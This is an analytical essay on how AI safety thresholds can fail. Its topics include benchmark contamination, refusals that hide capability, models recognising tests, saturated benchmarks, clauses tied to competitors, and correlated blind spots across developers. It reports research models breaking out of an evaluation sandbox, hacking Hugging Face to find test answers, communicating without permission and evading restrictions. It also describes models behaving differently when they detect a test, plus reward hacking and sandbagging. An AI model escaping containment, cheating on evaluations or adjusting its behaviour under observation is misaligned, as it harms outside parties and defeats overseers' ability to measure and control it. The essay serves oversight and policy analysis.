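Causal Goodhart requires someone to act on the system, but they need not intend to mislead anyone. A teacher who drills students in exam technique raises their marks, but the marks then become a poorer guide to what the students know. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to decline questions about pathogens, the model's score on a biology test falls while its knowledge stays the same. The developer may have done this purely to protect the public.

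Only adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For a regulator, that party could be the developer, which may choose its methods knowing which test counts, much as some banks chose lenient risk models. It could also be the AI model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term only for a model that actively manipulates the measure. It describes the models in its own experiments as too weak to do this but says later ones might well manage it. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's computers to look for test answers.

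*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and questions whether Goodhart's original law was about regressional error. The second objection seems right, because regressional error exists before anyone turns the test into a target, though it can still put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Test material in the training data

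Contamination means that a model has met test material during training. A well-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that require a model to repair faults in public software. OpenAI had treated progress on such tasks as important to its Preparedness Framework, but stopped reporting scores on this test in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original human repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

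OpenAI also found errors that could make scores too low. It selected 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the full set. For example, some tests rejected a correct repair because it didn't use a function name that the task had never mentioned. A model that failed all the faulty tasks and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the faulty tasks may account for some of that slowdown.

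Experiments that deliberately contaminate training data show roughly how much contamination can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a small open model on six tests. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5%, and one trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%. A third version, trained on slightly fewer than 15,000 examples that included three copies of all six tests, averaged 53.3%. Contamination therefore produced more than half the improvement of the larger clean dataset with about 1% as many examples.

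*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) studied 47 public models and 74 given known doses of contamination. On its measure, leaked test questions raised accuracy by 0.187, while the accuracy of a control trained only on legitimate material barely changed (−0.012). Contamination was fairly uniform among the public models, and it raised scores but rarely changed which model came out ahead.

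This is less reassuring for a threshold than for a ranking of models. If a developer compares a model's score with that of human experts, an inflated score can lead to unnecessary safeguards. Inflation matters less when the developer clears a new model because it scores below an older one already judged safe, since both scores are inflated by a similar amount. The exception is when the older model saw more of the test. The new model could then score lower despite being more capable, and the developer could clear a dangerous model.

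### Knowledge behind a refusal

Safety training tends to lower scores on tests of dangerous subjects. A model that refuses a question about toxins gets no credit for it, even if it could answer correctly, but someone who gets past the refusal can still use that knowledge. According to the Frontier Model Forum, standard safety training masks abilities that even people with few resources could currently access. The Forum therefore lists it as good practice to keep less restricted versions of models for testing only.

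In September 2026, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Opus 5.5, which had reduced safety training, on planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign (*System Card*, 2026). With the ordinary version, a low score could have meant either that the model lacked the skill or that it was unwilling. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

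Anthropic has also published a figure for a related effect, the drop in test scores caused by safeguards placed around a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that those safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Terminal-Bench test, on tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. The drop could be much larger on a test of dangerous knowledge, where a well-behaved model should refuse many of the questions. An outside tester had already found in July that a safeguard on the earlier Fable 5 was handing the hardest tasks to an older model, so the scores partly measured the older model's performance.

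A developer can avoid this error by testing the less restricted version. Anthropic did so in September, when it based its threshold assessments on Mythos 5.1.

### Weak elicitation

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists five influences on a score: the model itself, the software around it, the choice of test cases, contamination, and elicitation. It adds that researchers who study contamination and those who study elicitation seldom cite one another. A developer might therefore carefully rule out leaked answers but never report how hard it tried to bring out the model's ability.

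Recent measurements show that the test set-up can greatly affect results, although they concern a model's inclinations more than its abilities. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the systems around it during a cybersecurity evaluation. When the company added the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, that tendency could fall more than 100-fold. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by Britain's AI Security Institute on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The Institute's results differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the prompt was phrased as a question.

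It is hard to know when testers have tried enough. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match their effort to what a realistic attacker could achieve, with a margin for later improvement. People often find better prompts and tools soon after a model's release, so a model that fails a test today may pass it in a few months without further training. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to carry them out.

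### When every new model passes

Anthropic could no longer use its best tests of automated AI research to distinguish between models because the tests had become saturated. This problem is widespread. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), of which 29 showed high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high.

A saturated test, on which models score near the maximum, gives much the same result for a model just past the threshold and for one far beyond it. It also can't show that a model is below the threshold. If every new model passes a test of laboratory knowledge, the developer can either treat them all as dangerous or look for other evidence, which is often less precise.

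Small score differences near the top are also weak evidence. If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the random choice of questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points. But *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that in an old and partly leaked test, most of the useful information comes from the few hard questions that models have not yet seen. If 50 such questions remain and a model answers half of them correctly, the standard error on those questions is about 7 points.

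Contamination generally makes a model look more capable than it is, while suppression and weak elicitation make it look less capable. These errors can't be relied on to cancel out, because they tend to affect different tests. Leaked answers are most likely in public tests of general skills such as programming. Refusals are most common on the dangerous subjects that thresholds are meant to cover, so scores there are probably more likely to be too low than too high.

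### Models that recognise a test

Models can often recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Models can also deliberately underperform, and the Frontier Model Forum tells testers to check for this when a score is low. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark, compared with 34% otherwise.

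The 43% figure counts transcripts in which an automated judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers don't know how far to adjust the results. The problem is probably most serious for tests of whether a model behaves well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because remarks about being tested appeared so often in the model's output.

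Training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* recounts that when OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert behavior fell but the models became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test of AI models' dangerous abilities caused harm. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, to learn what they could do and what safeguards they would need. The model mainly responsible for the harm was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had left off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity in order to estimate the models' maximum ability.

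The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They got out, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* stresses that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

The models ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also copied some private test data into a public dataset, gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

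The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed to the incident. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before, and some of them may have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the attack. Testers need hard tasks to avoid saturation, but a model that rarely gives up may try unauthorised actions when a task is impossible. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the prototype's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it.

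Most of the models already had answers that the test would have accepted, so the attack did not raise their scores. They carried on because they had wrongly inferred that the scoring was stricter. Their scores would have overstated their skill at the assigned tasks, since they had cheated. The attack was much better evidence of what they could do.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's full account. For it, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, independently examined the models' behavior.

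OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. It also isolated its research systems more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever models of roughly this level use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company announced in November that it now trains frontier models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

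### Did thresholds cause the attack?

Thresholds give developers a reason to run tests like this one. To show that a model is below a cyber threshold, a developer has to measure the model's full ability, which it can't do with a version that refuses the tasks. Threshold decisions depend on such results, as OpenAI's August warning about Astra did. Without thresholds, a company might have less reason to test a model with its safeguards off, especially a model it doesn't plan to sell.

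But developers would run many of these tests anyway, because they need to know what customers could do with a model and which requests to block, and because good results on cybersecurity tasks help sell it. Anthropic also runs ExploitGym, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 presents cyber evaluations separately from those under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The misbehavior at OpenAI also began before the July test. In May, models were already communicating without permission and reaching the internet during training runs. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in July did not grasp its significance.

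The demand for thorough tests explains why the filters were off, but not why OpenAI also left these evaluations unmonitored. Measuring full ability requires a model that doesn't refuse, but a monitor that only watches for trouble has no obvious effect on the score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. It estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

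By mid-August every major AI lab, not just OpenAI, had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, reports that a Meta model under development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a configuration error. Using outside testers therefore doesn't remove the danger. The public may also not hear of every incident. Booth notes that the laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

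A threshold also led to some of the precautions that followed. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also pointed to its framework's commitment to pause development at the Critical level. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that once the company decided Astra might be at that level, it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools.

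## Do safeguards loosen when competition is fiercest?

A developer can measure a model's abilities accurately and still respond with weak safeguards because a competitor is close behind. Basel II had a similar weakness. Its capital requirements tended to loosen in good years, while risk was building, and tighten in recessions. The evidence that AI frameworks loosen under competition is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their promises depend on what competitors do, but OpenAI tightened its actual safeguards in 2026 while it was under heavy commercial pressure.

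AI has no obvious equivalent of the business cycle, but the pace of capability progress and the closeness of competitors could play a similar role. Suppose the safeguards for a new model take three months to build. A developer with an eight-month lead can wait for them and still be five months ahead, but a developer with a one-month lead would end up two months behind. Waiting also means giving up more progress when capabilities improve faster. If Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as they did until late 2025, as METR estimates, the company gives up about as much progress in a three-month delay as it did in a six-month delay then. A framework is procyclical if it gives weaker protection when progress is fast and the race is close.

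### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's earlier policies had an escape clause, which GovAI found was much broader in the second version. OpenAI announced a similar provision in April 2025, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
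| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Another developer passes one of Anthropic's thresholds, or is "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | Adjust its requirements, but keep its safeguards at "a level more protective" |

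Anthropic's first clause covered a rogue developer, but its second could apply to any competitor with inadequate safeguards, even one that had not finished its model. Anthropic could therefore have acted on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires an actual release, which outsiders can observe. Google DeepMind says more generally that its measures protect society only if other developers adopt similar ones.

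The current Anthropic policy instead lists two situations in which the company promises to delay development and release for as long as it needs to make its models safe. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In this case, the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then match or exceed their protection.

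Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but it doesn't commit to one. The promises are therefore procyclical by design, because the duty to wait is strongest when waiting would disadvantage Anthropic least. They may soon matter in practice, because in November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the AI research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Whether it must delay may now depend mainly on what it knows about its competitors.

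Anthropic may know little about its competitors, and its policy concedes that it will often lack the information to tell where it stands relative to them. GovAI points out that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same. The two versions might lead to the same result if every company knew what the others were doing. Without that knowledge, the new policy favors weaker safeguards than the old one did, except for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic promises to keep regardless.

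### How small increases add up

All of these clauses depend on marginal risk. Every developer can be correct that its own model adds little danger, yet the claim can still be misleading. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI and a 10% chance with either of two unguarded models. If only one developer adds safeguards, the attacker uses the other model and the chance stays at 10%. Each developer can truthfully say its own model makes no difference, but together the two models raise the attacker's chance of success by eight percentage points.

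The accepted level of risk can also creep upwards. Suppose the riskiest model on the market has a risk of 100 on some agreed scale. Five other developers then release models in turn, and each accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model so far. Their risks are 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161. The last developer accepts 61% more risk than the starting level, though no developer went more than 10% above the one before. If attackers can choose among the models, the riskiest one matters most.

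This calculation assumes that every developer uses its full allowance, that none tightens its safeguards in the meantime, and that each compares itself with the latest model instead of the first. If they all used the original level as their baseline, none would go above 110. The calculation also assumes that developers can measure a 10% difference in risk, which they can't. Poor measurement might make the steps smaller or larger, but it would also make it easier for a developer under pressure to describe a large step as a small one.

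Several existing rules could slow or break the chain. The fixed baselines in the big developers' biological thresholds help a little, but they don't stop a developer from weakening the safeguards those thresholds trigger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would help more. If it kept the risk of OpenAI's model below the competitor's, the risk would fall with each step. But a more capable model could have better safeguards and still be more dangerous overall.

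Anthropic relies on disclosure and approval. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to that risk, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even when they add little to the overall risk. These rules would make it harder for the company to increase the risk from its models quietly, but they don't limit how high that risk can go.

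This chain of events is so far hypothetical. Anthropic's current policy describes a race in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, and says that this "has not yet arisen". Anthropic rewrote its earlier policy instead of keeping its commitment to pause and relying on the escape clause. GovAI thought that relying on the clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't.

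### Revising a rule before it applies

A developer can avoid a burdensome requirement by changing its framework. Anthropic's change log describes several revisions that made requirements easier to meet, some of them made shortly before those requirements would have applied.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to have defined the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by skilled insiders, though its staff had disagreed about this. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to allow this. It introduced its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. In February 2026 it turned its hardest security requirements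 into recommendations for the industry. By then its leaders thought its models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years.

In the July 2026 revision, Anthropic also decided that the AI research threshold would not be met if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but other sources of progress slowed, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect progress that keeps accelerating. Four months later, Anthropic still declared that it had met the threshold.

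The change log also includes additions. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In April 2026 it let the Trust request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Most of these additions concerned more distant capabilities or the company's procedures, while the relaxations in May 2025 and February 2026 concerned expensive requirements that were about to apply or might soon. One would expect this pattern if pressure shaped the revisions.

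This pattern is also roughly what we would expect if Anthropic was learning. A company learns most about a requirement when it tries to meet it, and some of the original requirements were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But if learning were the whole explanation, Anthropic should sometimes have found that a requirement it was about to face was too weak. The log has no equally clear example of this, though there have been few revisions, and each of Anthropic's stated reasons is plausible on its own.

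OpenAI's timing looks more suspicious at first. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, it announced that it would revise the framework that set this threshold and committed OpenAI to pausing there. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says that the team still exists.

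But OpenAI's changes to its practice in August made its safeguards stricter. OpenAI said its new approach would extend beyond the existing framework, and it had already begun to require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behaved as intended. It also had a reasonable case for rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, as Axios notes. It also focused on whether a model was safe to release, which was little help with a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

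OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety arguments before continuing large training runs. This requirement would be stricter than a threshold in one respect, because developers would have to justify each run even if no test had shown a dangerous capability. Its effect would still depend on how much evidence OpenAI demanded and whether anyone could refuse permission. The timing of the rewrite is therefore little indication of whether the new requirements will be weaker.

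### Releasing a model early

A developer might also hurry to release a model before a requirement applies to it. Suppose a company expects its next round of tests to show that a model needs new safeguards, which would take two months to install. If it releases the model before the tests, it gains two months of sales, and withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder than delaying its release.

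The evidence for this is much weaker than for the revision of thresholds, and the argument relies almost entirely on incentives. The nearest thing to a public example is the accusation, reported in April 2025, that OpenAI had lowered its safety standards to release models faster and had been late with reports on its safety tests. Even if the accusation is true, it would show that the company was in a hurry, not that it was trying to beat a particular requirement. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, because a release date also depends on competitors, customers and whether the product works.

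How much a developer could gain by releasing a model early depends on the framework's design. An early release could avoid the safeguards for OpenAI's "High" level for a while, but it would help less at the "Critical" level, where safeguards also apply during development. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before releasing it, though it could have tried to release the model first.

Anthropic's Risk Reports leave a smaller gap. Each report covers the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so it could leave out a model released just after that date, and the next report may not appear for another six months. But if Anthropic judges that a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

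### Would one developer's pause make the world safer?

Anthropic defends the competitor clauses with an argument about collective action. It writes that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence over industry practice and government policy. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

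Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition asking Washington to support an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone without falling behind. American companies and officials also fear that a unilateral pause would give China the lead.

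In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both cooperated. This explains why a company might not pause, but not whether it should. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a pause by one company could be bad for everyone. That is true only if losing a careful developer at the frontier is more dangerous than the model it would otherwise have built. Nobody has measured either danger. The answer also depends on whether competitors would take the lead and carry on as before, or slow down because the developer that paused was no longer pushing them. GovAI thought a pause would also have been a credible warning, which might have led governments to act.

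Every developer can also make this argument, since each can believe that it is more responsible than its competitors. If they all rely on it, none of them pauses, including any that are wrong about being more responsible.

The strength of the collective-action argument against pausing depends heavily on how long the pause would last. Karnofsky was worried about a pause that might last years, and a company that stopped alone for that long would probably lose most of its influence. A leading developer would lose far less by pausing for a few weeks, so the argument is a much weaker reason to refuse a short pause.

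OpenAI and Anthropic now both want common rules. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks and hinted at a coordinated plan. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. One aim was to keep cautious companies from losing ground to competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for legislation to slow frontier development. These proposals are consistent with the companies' claim that competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, but they also let each company support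 a slowdown without slowing down first.

### Two pauses during a close race

OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training in August 2026 is the best evidence against the idea that safeguards always loosen under competition. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had announced revenue of more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Both companies were preparing to go public. A few days before the pause, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

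OpenAI nevertheless went ahead with its two-week pause, which covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned run and stopped much of its other work on Astra until it could move that work to more secure systems. OpenAI said the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause would affect later ones.

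The company paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. 凤凰网 describes a series of incidents before this pause. In one, a model training on search tasks got around OpenAI's restrictions and used public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

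Both pauses followed incidents, so they also fit the second half of the definition of procyclicality, in which a rule tightens once harm has begun. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it underestimated the model's abilities. In August, however, the Astra threshold gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by six weeks, and says no safety incident caused the delay.

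Competition may even have encouraged caution. AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, and several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Investors can also disagree about how cautious a company should be. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, while another found them credible.

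Outsiders can't easily check why a company pauses. Liu mentions online commenters who suspected that OpenAI's pause was marketing, or that companies might use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. The computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring requires is harder to dismiss as marketing. But a company trying to repair its reputation after a serious breach might be willing to commit that computing power for a while, so outsiders will learn more by seeing whether OpenAI keeps the safeguards after public attention fades.

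Anthropic has made one promise that could spread safeguards between competitors. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and it could do the same at a similar or lower cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it. OpenAI's monitoring might qualify, for example, if Anthropic concluded that it worked better than its own. GovAI welcomes the promise as support for a "race to the top" and hopes other companies will copy it. The promise is likely to work best for cheap safeguards. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, and it decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough and the costs are similar.

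## Do developers share the same blind spots?

Developers that copy one another's safeguards and tests may also copy one another's mistakes. If they all rely on the same threat models and tests, they are likely to miss a dangerous ability that one of them might have noticed by using a different approach. Investors made a similar shared mistake with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

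### Three rating agencies, one mistake

In the early 2000s, American banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. They divided each pool into slices. The lowest slices took the first losses from defaults, so the top slice lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted.

The safety of the top slice therefore depended mostly on whether borrowers would default at the same time. Suppose a pool has 1,000 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 200 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, that will practically never happen. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall nationwide, and each borrower's chance of default is 30% if they fall and 7.8% if they don't. Each borrower's overall chance of default is still 10%, but the top slice now has about a 10% chance of losing money.

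Few investors examined the underlying loans. Most relied on ratings from three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. The *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), from the official American inquiry, found that Moody's gave its highest rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those rated triple-A in 2006, 83% later lost that rating. Moody's had not allowed enough for falling lending standards or a steep drop in house prices. American capital rules also used the ratings, so a bank needed only $1.60 of capital for $100 of triple-A mortgage securities, compared with $4 for ordinary mortgages.

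The holders seemed varied. They included American investment banks, insurers, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and European banks such as IKB in Germany. They had different regulators and businesses, but they had all relied on the same ratings, which classed these securities as safe. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 of the securities, and the same day Standard & Poor's warned that it might downgrade 612. Many holders discovered their mistake and tried to sell at the same time, much as banks do under a common VaR limit.

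Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three major credit rating agencies did not give investors independent opinions. Their data came mainly from years of rising house prices, and the banks that issued the securities chose and paid them, so a strict agency risked losing business. The ratings were only one cause of the crisis, but they help explain why so many institutions made the same mistake.

### When a better test makes the group worse off

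Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two companies that take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each can use its own human evaluators or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either company's evaluators. They proved that in some cases each company does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would make better hires on average if both used their own evaluators.

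This happens because, when both companies use the algorithm, the one that hires second takes the next name on the same list, errors included. When they use separate evaluators, the second company gets a fresh judgement of the remaining candidates. The loss does not require a crisis or sudden shock.

The theorem does not apply directly to AI developers, because they don't choose from a shared pool of models the way companies choose from a shared pool of candidates. But the underlying problem could still arise, since a developer that picks the most accurate test available has no reason to consider how much its competitors would have gained from a second opinion.

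When developers use AI models to grade tests, the models may be a shared source of error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### The arithmetic of missing a danger together

Suppose three developers have models with the same dangerous ability, and any one set of tests has a 20% chance of missing it. If the developers use independent sets of tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they share one set and it gives each of them the same result, the chance is 20%, or 25 times as high.

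Real batteries are likely to fall in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that, with probability ρ, a common factor gives all three developers the same result, and that otherwise their results are independent. If p is the chance that one battery misses the ability, then

P(all three miss) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p³.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two developers' results.

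| Correlation (ρ) | All three miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 34.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the chance that everyone misses the danger. But as the last column shows, at least one developer is much more likely to miss it with independent batteries than with a shared one. If a single unguarded model is enough to cause a catastrophe, and developers keep their findings to themselves, the shared battery is safer. Independent batteries help when a developer that finds the ability warns the others and they act on the warning, because the danger then goes unnoticed only if all three miss it.

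A shared battery may also be more accurate. If the three developers pooled their experts and cut the miss rate to 5%, they would all miss the ability 5% of the time. That is slightly better than three separate batteries with a correlation of 0.25.

### How much developers share

Frontier developers largely agree on which risks to watch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and lists the threats each covered in December 2025.

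| Risk | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks (including malware) | 11 |
| Radiological or nuclear weapons | 6 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous action | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |

Developers also use similar reasoning to decide which risks to list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features of a suitable risk: the model adds to what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and large, the path to that harm is credible, and the harm could be instant or irreversible. The Forum reports that all of its members cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behavior. Their threat models also draw on independent researchers'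 findings, so an error in an influential study could affect several companies.

The tests overlap less. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examined seven ways of measuring biological risk and found that four were used by only one company. For example, only Anthropic runs trials of how much a model helps experts. The clearest case of a shared test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use.

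Developers can share a blind spot even if their tests have no questions in common. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and find that most tests measure planning and laboratory knowledge. The later stages, preparing a weapon for use and delivering it, have no generally accepted AI-specific tests. Developers could therefore all underestimate a model that helps mainly with those stages.

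Developers also rely on some of the same outside evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR has carried out reviews at both companies. Because METR helped develop the idea of these frameworks, its assumptions could affect both the rules and the reviews. But an outside evaluator can add an independent view, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic about how fast AI research was accelerating.

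Errors can also spread through comparisons between models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon measure what a model adds to tools already available, and Google may relax its security for a model that resembles widely available ones with no record of severe harm. If one developer wrongly judges a model safe and releases it, competitors may count it among the available tools and wrongly conclude, even after running their own tests, that their similar models add no danger.

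### Risks that frameworks leave out

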